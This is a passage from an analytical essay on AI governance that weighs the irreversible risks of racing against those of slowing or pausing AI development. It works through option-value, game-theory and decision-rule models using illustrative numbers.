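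Even a small chance of that would matter, though. Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of a permanently failed AI transition from 20% to 10%, but has a chance *e* of never ending. If a future without advanced AI is worth a fraction *m* of a successful one, and we ignore the other costs of delay, slowing is better when

*e* < 0.1 / (0.9 − *m*).

If a future without advanced AI is worth nothing by comparison, slowing is better only if *e* is below about 11%. If it is worth half as much, the limit rises to 25%.

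Carlsmith thinks that never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doubts that people could avoid developing it if they tried. Too many groups could build it, a new government could pull out of an agreement, and secret research would be hard to detect. He expects even a ban of several decades to be difficult to sustain. He also wants rules that let developers proceed to each new level of capability by meeting a standard, rather than a single pause that somebody must eventually decide to end. A ban without such a route is the most likely to continue by default, although some supporters would still choose it because it is simpler.

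### The option to regulate later

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, uses option value to argue against hasty AI laws. Despite common complaints that AI is moving faster than the law, Rinehart thinks legislators should often let the gap grow, because they will write better rules once they can see where the problems are.

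Rinehart compares a regulator to a firm with an investment opportunity. The regulator can act now or keep the option to act later, and acting now means giving up some flexibility. While a regulator waits, existing law still lets agencies protect consumers and recall dangerous products. By his count, more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on AI.

This approach is sensible for harms that a court can later compensate, such as discrimination by a biased hiring program, but it works less well for an AI takeover. Rinehart writes that if people are worried about existential risks, "detection is more important than prevention", but detection helps only if people can still act on what they find. Without a law, companies might not run the tests that would detect the danger.

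Whether a legislature should wait to pass a rule depends on both how hard the rule would be to repeal and how much damage could happen before it passes. Suppose the rule costs 10 a year for ten years, there is a 30% chance that the danger it addresses is real, and the legislature will find out after one year. If the danger is real, waiting allows damage *d* in the first year, and the legislature then needs the rule for the other nine years, at a cost of 90. Waiting costs 0.3 × (*d* + 90) on average.

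Introducing the rule now costs 10 in the first year. It costs another 90 if the danger is real, or if the danger is imaginary and the government fails to repeal the rule. If *u* is the chance that the government keeps an unnecessary rule, acting now is cheaper when

0.3 × *d* > 10 + 63*u*.

With damage of 50, the government should act now only if *u* is below about 8%, meaning it is very good at repealing rules. With damage of 200, it should act now as long as *u* is below 79%. Once the damage exceeds about 243, it should act now even if it would never repeal anything.

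The damage from a takeover would be far above that level, so supporters of slowing are not very worried about laws that stay in force too long. But in the example, an unnecessary rule wastes only 90. If the rule could deprive humanity of advanced AI forever, both possible losses would be enormous, and the size of *d* alone would no longer settle the comparison.

### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

Environmental economists have worked on the same problem since the 1990s. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, considered a society that does not know how harmful a pollutant is but expects to learn. It may want to emit less now because it might not be able to undo the damage, but it may also want to invest less in pollution control because it could waste money on equipment it turns out not to need. According to Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility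 and Environmental Policy Design*, the outcome in Kolstad's model depends on factors including how quickly the pollutant decays and how quickly the equipment wears out.

Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) calls the lasting expense of a policy its sunk cost and the permanent damage it prevents its "sunk benefit". An ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both. Omitting the sunk cost biases the analysis toward early action, while omitting the sunk benefit biases it against.

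In his simplest model, a government can permanently end all emissions of a pollutant at a cost of *k* for each ton emitted per year. Let *θ* be the harm that a ton of the pollutant does each year. It moves up and down unpredictably, with no expected trend. If *r* is the discount rate and *δ* is the share of the pollutant that decays each year, the government should act once *θ* reaches

*θ** = [*η* / (*η* − 1)] × *k* × *r* × (*r* + *δ*).

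Here *η* is a number greater than 1 that falls as *θ* becomes more volatile, so more uncertainty means a higher threshold. (Pindyck calls it *γ*.)

In his numerical example, *k* is $6,667, *r* is 4%, *δ* is 2% and *θ* has an annual volatility of 20%, which makes *η* equal to 2. Under an ordinary analysis, the government should act once the harm reaches $16 a ton. Uncertainty doubles this threshold to $32. With the harm at $20 today, acting now would bring a net gain of $0.5 billion, but the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait. If the volatility were 40%, it should wait until the harm reached almost $60.

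Permanent damage makes earlier action more attractive. If the pollutant never decayed, the threshold would fall from $32 to about $21. But that is still twice the threshold an ordinary analysis would recommend, and in Pindyck's model more uncertainty always means more delay. This is because adopting the policy commits society to all of its future costs, whereas waiting a little longer adds only the pollution emitted in the meantime. Pindyck acknowledges that assuming none of a policy's costs can be recovered may be extreme.

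With AI, the reverse may be true. A slowdown causes losses each month, but a government can usually end it and prevent further losses. A month of unrestrained development might include the release of a system that nobody can withdraw. In that case the AI transition is the large commitment, like Pindyck's policy, and slowing resembles waiting, so his reasoning favours slowing. It would favour speed only if the slowdown were harder to stop than the transition.

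Before Pommeret and Prieur, most work on both kinds of irreversibility had concluded that governments that ignored them would act too soon. One reason, noted by Gollier and colleagues, was that people rarely want to take back past emissions. In Kolstad's climate simulations, they never did. People who regretted a failed AI transition, however, would want to undo it.

Pommeret and Prieur find that the balance depends on how expensive the policy is. If society can control pollution cheaply, it can pollute more now because it has a good option to act later. If control is expensive, that option is less attractive and society should pollute less from the start. They conclude that a society that ignores both irreversibilities may pollute too much. By the same reasoning, governments that could halt AI cheaply at short notice would have less reason to slow it today. The employees who signed *Pacing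 the Frontier* said that the tools to do so do not exist yet, which is a reason to build them and to be more careful until they exist.

### Abrupt progress when restraint ends

A slowdown can also do harm when it ends. Suppose governments stop companies from training more powerful models but let people use existing ones. Chipmakers keep selling chips to run those models, and researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. When governments lift the limit, developers can use all the extra chips and better methods for training at once. People call this build-up an overhang, and Carlsmith worries that it could harm a civilisation that has not had time to adapt.

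Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued through a two-year pause, developers would afterwards need only an eighth as much. The estimate's margin of error runs from 5 to 14 months, so the computing power needed could fall by a factor of 3 to 28. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would work on them, with less computing power for experiments. Automated research could have the opposite effect.

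The danger of a sudden jump depends on the kind of risk AI carries. Rapid progress is an advantage in Gan's model, but it is a serious problem if haste itself causes mistakes. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, going twice as fast doubles the total risk when *ζ* is 2 and leaves it unchanged when *ζ* is 1.

The table combines this with Gan's fitted productivity for safety research and the assumption that a two-year pause stores up two years of progress. It shows the total hazard of making that progress after the pause as a share of the total without a pause. It excludes the danger from existing models during the pause.

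| Time taken to catch up | Hazard if *ζ* = 1 | Hazard if *ζ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 211% |
| 6 months | 23% | 94% |
| 1 year | 19% | 37% |
| 2 years | 13% | 13% |

If haste is harmful and developers catch up in three months, the pause more than doubles the hazard, despite two extra years of safety research. If they take a year to catch up, the pause cuts the hazard by almost two thirds. At half the fitted productivity and with *ζ* = 2, the pause lowers the hazard only if catching up takes more than about 11 months.

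An abrupt restart after a pause could cancel the protection gained by waiting, and might make a permanent failure of the transition more likely, but people could prevent this by limiting how fast developers catch up. The risk is therefore a good reason to prefer pacing to a pause, or to lift a pause in stages. It is not a separate way for a slowdown to become permanent.

The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump in AI capabilities may be when it ends, and the more reason officials have to fear ending it. They might then keep extending the pause, possibly into a permanent ban, because of a danger the pause created.

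### Enforcement that concentrates power

The most serious danger is that enforcing a limit on AI might require something close to a world government. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that a global government able to enforce a moratorium would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. The essay does not explain how, but Carlsmith gives a fuller account of why a worldwide limit would tend to concentrate power.

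He sees much less danger in most national regulation, because a regulator could block the development of a new model without itself controlling the most powerful AI. Governments already have this sort of power over many technologies. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines that others make. Similarly, a company could give an AI regulator confidential evidence that a new model was safe to develop and, if the regulator agreed, go on competing with other companies.

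The arrangement is much harder to copy between rival countries. Suppose that the United States and China agree to stop at the present level of AI until an international agency approves the next step:

1. An American company asks the agency to approve a more capable model.
2. To judge whether the model would be safe, the inspectors have to know how the company plans to build it. Some of them are Chinese, or may secretly work for China.
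3. Each country suspects the other of running hidden projects on computers that inspectors have missed. Any method that leaks could speed those projects up and shorten the time that the agreement buys.
4. The US government refuses to hand over the evidence, so the agency can't approve the model.

The two countries could avoid this problem by sharing their methods freely, but then the leading country would lose much of its advantage, and the agreement might turn into a single joint project. They could also approve nothing, which would leave them with a ban and no way to end it. Or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on everyone else and decide alone when to go ahead. Carlsmith hopes that better ways to verify safety without revealing secrets might offer another solution, but nobody has shown that they would work.

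A joint project would concentrate control over advanced AI in one organisation, and a dominant enforcer would concentrate it in one country. Amodei described a version of the dominant enforcer in 2024, though not mainly for safety. He imagined a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain military superiority, deny its adversaries chips, and share AI's benefits with countries that cooperated. Carlsmith is especially worried about plans to enforce restraint through AI-powered military dominance, even if the dominant country is a democracy.

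Such a power could produce the lock-in that slowing AI was meant to prevent. It would have the strongest AI, the right to inspect everyone else's computers and no rival able to remove it. A later leader could keep these powers after the original danger had passed, or claim that the danger remained. Repealing the limit would require persuading the people who benefited from it, who might no longer need anyone else's consent.

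The longer a limit has to last, the more power governments need to enforce it. Governments can monitor computing power fairly easily, because a few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use such monitoring to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, if it tightened the limits as methods improved. To stop the methods from improving, governments would have to watch researchers all over the world, which he finds much more frightening.

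A worldwide ban that relied only on monitoring chips would probably fail long before it became permanent, and the people who broke it might be less careful than those who kept it. A ban that lasted for centuries would need far more intrusive enforcement, unless nearly everyone stopped wanting advanced AI. A slowdown could therefore realistically become permanent only under a government that nobody can remove. Without such a government, a ban that lasted too long would mainly delay the benefits of AI, although this would be a very large loss for people who died before it ended.

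A limit should be judged against what would happen without one. A company or country that won an unrestrained race might gain the same kind of dominance, and Carlsmith notes that slowing could leave more time to protect checks and balances. Governments that do not believe misaligned AI will take over might still join an agreement to stop a rival from becoming dominant. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the chance of a permanent takeover was 4.5% and the chance of a permanent seizure of power was 3%. A worldwide limit that halved the chance of takeover would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a seizure of power to 5%, but not if it raised it to 6%. Carlsmith does not think the net effect is obvious.

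He suggests several ways to make enforcement harder to abuse, such as dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring them to publish what they do, and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date helps most against the sort of drift that happened in Germany, because the powers end unless somebody renews them. It offers little protection against a ruler who already controls the forces that are supposed to obey the expiry date.

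Countries could also avoid creating a central enforcer by building their approved data centres where the other parties could easily attack them. If one country expelled the inspectors and resumed training, its rivals could destroy its computers. This would keep the power to enforce the agreement divided among several countries, but it could turn a dispute over inspections into a war.

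## Whether waiting keeps the choice open when rivals continue

Enforcing a limit on everyone risks concentrating power, but a limit that binds only some developers leaves the others free to go ahead. The planner in the option-value model has no rivals, so wild land the planner leaves alone this year can still be developed next year. If a neighbour could build on the land in the meantime, waiting would leave the choice to the neighbour. The irreversibility argument's fourth premise, that people who hold back now can still go ahead later, therefore depends on what rivals do.

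### What it costs to lose the choice

Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A dictatorship that built AI first might dominate other countries for good. Anyone who fears that a rushed AI transition could permanently entrench a ruler has to accept that a delay could do the same by letting an authoritarian rival win.

In the worked example, going ahead at once is worth 20, and waiting for a warning that catches 10% of the bad cases is worth 24.7. Let *c* be the chance that a rival completes the transition during the wait. Suppose that the rival's attempt also has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 300, and that its success is worth *w* to the society that waited, instead of 100. Waiting is then worth

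(1 − *c*) × 24.7 + *c* × (0.8*w* − 60).

The table shows how large *c* can be before going ahead at once becomes the better choice.

| Value of a rival's success to the society that waited (*w*) | Highest *c* if the warning catches 10% of bad cases | Highest *c* if it catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (half as good as its own success) | 10.5% | 41% |
| 0 (no better than never having advanced AI) | 5.5% | 26% |
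| −300 (as bad as a failed transition) | 1.4% | 7.9% |

The last row makes sense only if the rival's rule would be both terrible and permanent.

The limits also assume that a society is certain to beat its rival if it goes ahead at once. If the rival still had a 5% chance of winning, and *w* were 0, going ahead would be worth only 16, and the 5.5% limit would rise to about 10%. The choice therefore depends on how much waiting adds to the rival's chance of winning.

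*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against racing for this reason. A race makes strategic sense only if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, but in that case the risks of war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy are also highest. This is a good argument for seeking an agreement, but it doesn't help a country whose rival refuses to make one.

### The suicide region

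Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which two countries deploy AGI even though both expect to lose by it. Let *V* be the value of safe AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the loss to each country if it isn't, and *I* the cost of deploying it. The country that deploys first is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share *S* of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

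Leader = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs because an AI catastrophe would ruin both countries, whichever of them caused it. It therefore cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Each country prefers to lead once

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*),

however large *D* is. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if

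*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*).

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. As an invented example, suppose that *π* is 0.8, *D* is 300, *I* is 10 and the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0. The thresholds are then 12.5 and 87.5. If *V* is 50, the leader can expect −30 and the follower −60, so each country would rather lead. Doubling *D* to 600 lowers these payoffs to −90 and −120. Leading is still better by 30, and the suicide region now extends to 162.5.

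A firm that faces a risky investment alone can avoid the loss by waiting, but waiting doesn't protect a country in Tan's race, because its rival's mistake would hurt it just as badly.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

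### Why near-disasters might not stop the race

Tan doubts the common expectation that a limited AI disaster would frighten countries into slowing down. Such a disaster might persuade both countries that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* cancels out of the decision.

Greater concern about catastrophe could even speed up the race if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Leading then looks better by a further 0.1 × *D*, where *D* is the loss from a catastrophe, because it replaces a more dangerous deployment with a safer one. This added advantage is 30 when *D* is 300 and 60 when *D* is 600, so a country that considers catastrophe worse has more reason to hurry.

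However, the cancellation is exact only if the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose both countries get 0 if neither deploys, and let *ρ* be the chance that the rival deploys if a country waits. In the example with equal safety, waiting is worth −60*ρ* and deploying is worth −30, so a country should deploy only if *ρ* is above 50%. If *D* is 600, it should deploy only if *ρ* is above 75%. So a larger catastrophe discourages deployment when there is some chance that the rival will hold back. A near-disaster that both countries witnessed could also lower *ρ*, since each would know that the other was frightened too.

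In a 2025 RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI would outweigh the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they modelled countries deciding whether to start a race, while the countries he considers are already racing and expect each other to continue. The disagreement is largely about how sure a country should be that its rival will go ahead.

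The response to the attack on Hugging Face supports each side in part. Within two months of the attack, the heads of several rival AI companies backed pacing, which is hard to explain if near-disasters change nothing. But the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their companies signed later in September, covers safety controls and audits and sets no limit on speed. Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord would not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

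### What liability would change

If the shared loss cancels out, a regulator could add a loss that falls only on the leader. Tan proposes that developers deposit money before they deploy AGI and forfeit the deposit if they deploy without independent safety certification. The penalty can't depend on the catastrophe happening, because there might be nobody left to collect it.

If the leader faces a penalty when its AI proves unsafe, its threshold for deploying rises with the size of the penalty. In the example, a penalty of 300 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 87.5, where deployment breaks even for the leader before counting the penalty. A penalty of 600, twice the ruin cost *D*, raises it to 162.5, where deployment breaks even for the two countries together. Tan therefore recommends setting liability at 2*D*. This would restore the value of waiting, because a country would no longer gain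 by rushing ahead of a rival that faced the same penalty.

Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat, and he thinks liability would work best for disasters that people could survive. A deposit also requires an authority that can hold the money and refuse to return it. A national government can do this to companies, but no court could easily do it to the United States or China.

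Sharing the prize would also help, since a country has less reason to rush if it benefits when its rival succeeds. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 46% of the prize for both countries to wait as long as is best for them jointly. A country with a large lead would probably refuse such a nearly even split.

### When both sides can afford to wait

Carlsmith gives an example that requires neither liability nor a shared prize. If your country rushes to build superintelligence and its rival doesn't, the risk of extinction is 50%. If only the rival rushes, it is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%.

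To compare the choices, suppose that extinction is worth 0 to you, a future led by your country 100, one led by the rival 40, and a shared future 70. If both rush, suppose that each is equally likely to get there first. Your country's expected payoffs are then:

| | The rival rushes | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Your country rushes | 33 | 50 |
| Your country holds back | 16 | 63 |

Your country should rush if its rival rushes, because 33 is more than 16, and hold back if its rival holds back, because 63 is more than 50. If the rival sees its own choice the same way, mutual restraint and a race are both stable, because neither country would gain by changing course alone.

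*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith's example is closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters who trust one another go after a stag and those who don't settle for hares. With the payoffs above, your country should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. Someone who insists that the rival will never cooperate can therefore help cause the race they predict.

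Restraint is stable here partly because a future led by the rival still has some value. If the value of a shared future is always halfway between the values of the two countries' futures, restraint stops being stable once a rival-led future is worth less than about 11. A government that considers permanent rule by its rival as bad as extinction would rush even if it knew the rival would hold back. Carlsmith also warns that leaders who don't believe in the danger may rush whatever anyone else does, and would not want an agreement.

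Some AI executives have expressed preferences that fit a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Hassabis was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if all his competitors would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

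Fudenberg and Koh then model two firms that each want to stop if and only if the other stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop instead of racing forever. If each finds out only after a delay, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining, and it is the only outcome if the firms trust each other too little. Faster detection can also backfire, because a firm may then prefer not to stop until it has proof that its rival has.

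In a later model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. They find three ranges of risk:

- If the risk is low, both firms race.
- If it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If it is high, pacing is stable and racing regardless is not.

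This is the opposite of Tan's conclusion that a larger catastrophe has no deterrent effect. The firms can respond to each other, and a leader that slows down reduces its own danger instead of just letting its rival cause the same disaster. In the pacing outcome, the leader may stop until its rival catches up, after which both advance at the speed of safety research. The leader loses its advantage but can still influence what happens next. But if the rival never slows down, the leader gives up its advantage for nothing. In one example with intermediate risk, a leader that paces until such a rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout.

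Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their most capable models, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone reacts.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) identify an outcome that is worse for the leader, in which the country ahead pauses because it fears catastrophe while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. They also find that mutual restraint becomes easier when winning brings a smaller advantage. They argue that a moratorium can be in each country's own interest, and two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.

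### How long a pause keeps the choice open

Even a pause that most developers join may leave out a holdout. Suppose that the holdout has a tenth of the leader's computing power and that better methods let it get *x* times as much out of its chips each year. If the leader stands still, the holdout can match its best model after

ln 10 / ln *x* years.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. At that rate, the holdout would catch up in about 2.2 years. At a sixfold yearly improvement, it would take about 1.3 years. Sixfold is slightly above the upper end of the estimate's margin of error, but a holdout could come close to it by improving its methods 2.8-fold and doubling its computing power each year.

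| Holdout's computing power, compared with the leader's | Years to catch up at 2.8-fold a year | Years to catch up at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| A tenth | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| A hundredth | 4.5 | 2.6 |

A pause of a year or two might therefore be safe if the holdout has a tenth of the leader's computing power, but a pause of many years would not be. If the holdout stole the leader's model weights, it could catch up at once.

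These times all assume that the leader pauses. If the leader paces instead, getting 50% more out of its computing power each year, the holdout that would have caught up in 2.2 years needs about 3.7. Pacing therefore keeps the choice open longer than a pause does when a rival refuses to slow down.

If a holdout caught up during a pause, a leader with ten times as many chips could restart and pull ahead again, provided it noticed in time. But if the pause had stopped the leader just short of a dangerous level of capability, the holdout could put everyone at risk merely by passing that level, and the leader's extra chips would not prevent that.

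A pause that both leading powers join can also become fragile. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the country behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a joint pause, but only 5.74 months after two years. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses could make cooperation last longer. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from deploying AGI, but fears it could set off a sprint near the end, when a country that is behind learns that its rival has almost finished.

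### One firm, one country or everyone

If a single firm stops, it keeps almost no options open for society, because its competitors will make the choice. The exception is what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", in which a firm that is six months ahead uses that time to work on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about firms that can credibly commit to caution, because their model predicts that rivals will slow down in response. Gan finds that rivals only partly match the slowdown, and that even this depends on how the prize is divided.

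A common rule could have a much larger effect than one firm's restraint. In Gan's illustrative model, a race between three companies leads to the same 18-month scenario, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to serve the companies' joint interests would extend the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 4.1%.

A national government can impose such a rule, so a slowdown by one country solves the problem between its own companies, but it keeps the choice open only while the country leads its foreign rivals. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time a rival would later need to catch up, while restricting the rival's research, or the spread of methods to it, lengthens that time. This supports Amodei's wish to combine pacing with export controls on chips.

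Lifland wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have the United States resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The option-value argument applies to this plan as long as the negotiations end before the United States loses its lead, but not to a national pause that continues regardless of what rivals do.

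If all the leading developers slow down, their position comes closest to that of the planner who still owns the land next year. They can go ahead later, but each keeps that choice only if it can detect cheating and restart before the cheater's lead becomes decisive. Each therefore has a reason to keep its chips, staff and best models ready during the slowdown. That readiness also makes cheating easier, because one that can restart quickly gives its rivals less warning if it breaks the agreement.

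## Choosing when both speed and delay can do permanent harm

Even a slowdown that every leading developer joins carries some risk of permanent harm. One developer might cheat and win the race, a war or pandemic might end civilisation during the delay, or the people who enforce the limit might never give up their powers. Moving fast also risks permanent harm, above all a takeover by misaligned AI. Since both courses risk irreversible harm, advice to avoid it can't settle the choice, and people need a rule for choosing between them.

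### Four rules applied to one case

Suppose one government decides for everyone whether to go ahead with the AI transition now or delay it for ten years.

- If it goes ahead now, there is a 6% chance of a permanent takeover. Otherwise the transition succeeds, which is worth 100.
- If it delays, there is a 2% chance of permanent disaster before the ten years are up, half from other catastrophes and half from an enforcer nobody can remove. Researchers use the time to find and repair half of the flaws that would have led to a takeover, so the later transition carries a 3% risk. Success is then worth 95, because people have gone without AI's benefits for ten years.

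Every permanent disaster counts as −300. The chance of avoiding one is 94% with speed and 0.98 × 0.97, or 95.1%, with delay.

The government could follow any of four rules:

- Expected value, with option value included: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, allow for what people could do with anything they learn, and choose the higher total.
- Maximin: choose the course whose worst possible outcome is least bad.
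- Maxipok, which Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013): maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.
- The irreversible harm precautionary principle, which Sunstein proposed in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006): if a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later.

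The table shows what each rule recommends in this case and in three variations on it.

| Rule | Original case | Delay lowers the value of success by 1%, not 5% | A permanent enforcer is worse than extinction (−400) | Researchers repair only a quarter of the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Speed (76 to 75.5) | Delay (79.3 to 76) | Speed (76 to 74.5) | Speed (76 to 69.7) |
| Maximin | Tie | Tie | Speed | Tie |
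| Maxipok | Delay | Delay | Delay | Speed |
| Irreversible harm principle | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |

Expected value favours speed by only half a point in the original case. Ignoring what researchers learn would give delay an expected value of 63.9 and make the gap look much larger than it is. Delay becomes the better choice if waiting ten years lowers the value of success by less than about 4.5%. At Carlsmith's death rate, about 7% of the people alive today would die in that time, so speed is better if only the interests of people alive today count, but delay is better if billions of years of later lives count too.

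The weakness of expected value is that nobody knows these probabilities. If the takeover risk were 7% instead of 6%, delay would have the higher expected value, and few people would claim to know the risk that precisely.

Maximin avoids the problem by ignoring probabilities, but it gives no answer in the original case because the worst outcome is equally bad either way. It favors one course only when the other could end worse, as in the third column, where it favors speed because of a 1% chance of permanent tyranny. It would do the same if that chance were one in a billion. Bostrom rejected maximin for existential risk because nobody can reduce the chance of extinction to zero. If every course might end in extinction, people following the rule would do whatever was most enjoyable if extinction were certain, which he thought meant partying as if there were no tomorrow.

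John Rawls, the philosopher best known for defending maximin, thought it suitable only in special conditions. One was that every option except the cautious one has an outcome people could hardly accept. A choice between a safe delay and a dangerous race would meet that condition, but in this case delay also has an outcome people could hardly accept.

A natural repair is to choose the course least likely to end in catastrophe, a rule known as maxipok. In the original case maxipok favours delay, which gives a 95.1% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 94% for speed. But if researchers fix only a quarter of the flaws, the chance after a delay falls to 93.6%, and maxipok favours speed. Under maxipok, a permanent ban on advanced AI is also a catastrophe if it would lose most of the future's potential.

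Maxipok treats all OK outcomes as equal. Someone following it would still choose delay if waiting cut the value of success from 100 to 60, as long as the result was not a catastrophe. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb, not a principle that always holds, and defended it by arguing that existential catastrophes are far worse than other losses. That defence works when the loss from delay is tiny compared with the value of the whole future. Expected value then gives nearly the same answer, so maxipok is mostly a shortcut for people who already give great weight to the long-term future.

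### When precaution points both ways

Sunstein's principle seems to fit the irreversibility argument well. A takeover would be irreversible, regulators know little about how likely it is, and a delay would let them keep the ability to prevent it. In the original case, the delay gives up 5% of the value of success.

However, the enforcer that nobody can remove is also irreversible, and regulators know little about that either, so by the same principle the government should pay to avoid the delay. Sunstein himself warned that precaution gives no guidance when each course risks irreversible harm, and that a strict version would forbid every course, including doing nothing. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) similarly describes regulation as a bundle of reduced risks and new harms, much like the technologies it is meant to control.

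To choose between speed and delay, the government has to compare how likely and how bad the two harms are, which is an expected-value calculation. But the principle can help it choose between kinds of delay, because some are easier to undo. Suppose that designing the delay better halves the chance of a permanent enforcer, from 1% to 0.5%. The value of delay then rises from 75.5 to 77.4, while the value of going ahead is 76, so in a close case like this one, the design of the delay can determine whether delay is the better choice.

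### Who has to prove what

People often try to settle whether to slow AI by assigning the burden of proof. Supporters of slowing say that developers should have to prove their systems safe, while opponents say that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to prove it dangerous. When the evidence is too poor to prove either claim, the side that bears the burden of proof loses.

Holding speed and delay to the same standard doesn't necessarily help. If the government accepted only courses with at least a 95% chance of avoiding permanent disaster, it would have to choose delay, but a 96% threshold would rule out both.

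In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for a common bias toward the status quo in debates about human enhancement. Many people think raising human intelligence would be bad, but almost nobody thinks lowering it would be good. Bostrom and Ord argued that anyone who opposes a change in both directions should explain why the present level happens to be about right. If they can't, they may just prefer things as they are.

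This test applies well to the speed of AI progress, because that speed results from investment, chip supplies and competition, and nobody chose it for its safety. Someone who opposes slowing AI should therefore say whether they want it to go faster. Matthew Barnett passes because he favours acceleration. Advocates of slowing also pass if they can say how slow would be too slow. The test is hardest for people who call any slowdown reckless but would be alarmed if progress doubled in speed.

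Those people may have a good explanation, because changing the speed can itself do harm, for example if a slowdown scares off investors or loses a lead over a rival. Bostrom and Ord devised a second version, the double reversal test, to deal with harms of this kind. Suppose a breakthrough in chips is about to double the speed of AI progress, and people agree to a limit that holds it at today's speed. Years later the effect of the breakthrough disappears, so keeping the limit would halve the speed. Anyone who would keep the limit then has a reason to support one now, even without a breakthrough.

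Both versions remove the advantage that today's speed gets from being familiar, but neither shows which speed is best. It would be better to base the burden of proof on how hard each step would be to undo. A one-month delay or a training run that developers can stop should need little evidence, while a permanent ban or the publication of a very capable model's weights should need a great deal. Because many short extensions could add up to a permanent ban, officials should also need stronger evidence each time they extend a limit.

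### A speed limit that adapts

A regulator setting a limit usually knows less than the company it regulates. In *Technology Speed Limits*, MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo ask what the regulator should do about that.

In one model, a technology is either good or dangerous for society, and nobody knows which at first. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale the technology up, and it cannot reverse that decision later. The firm and a regulator learn about the technology both from scaling it up, which risks irreversible harm, and from waiting, which postpones the benefits. The firm may learn more than the regulator. It is also less cautious than society, because it gains more than its share if the technology succeeds or bears less than its share of the harm if it fails.

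The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology in each period if it made the decision itself, using only its own information. It then sets that level as the firm's maximum. As evidence arrives, the maximum rises quickly, slowly or not at all. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit and prove that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee across everything the firm might learn or want.

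To see roughly why, compare three firms:

- A firm that knows nothing extra goes up to the limit, so society gets exactly what the regulator planned.
- A firm that has privately received good news would like to exceed the limit. It can't, so society misses a possible gain but does no worse than the plan.
- A firm that has privately received bad news may stay below the limit. Since even a firm with too little caution wants to hold back, society should want it to as well.

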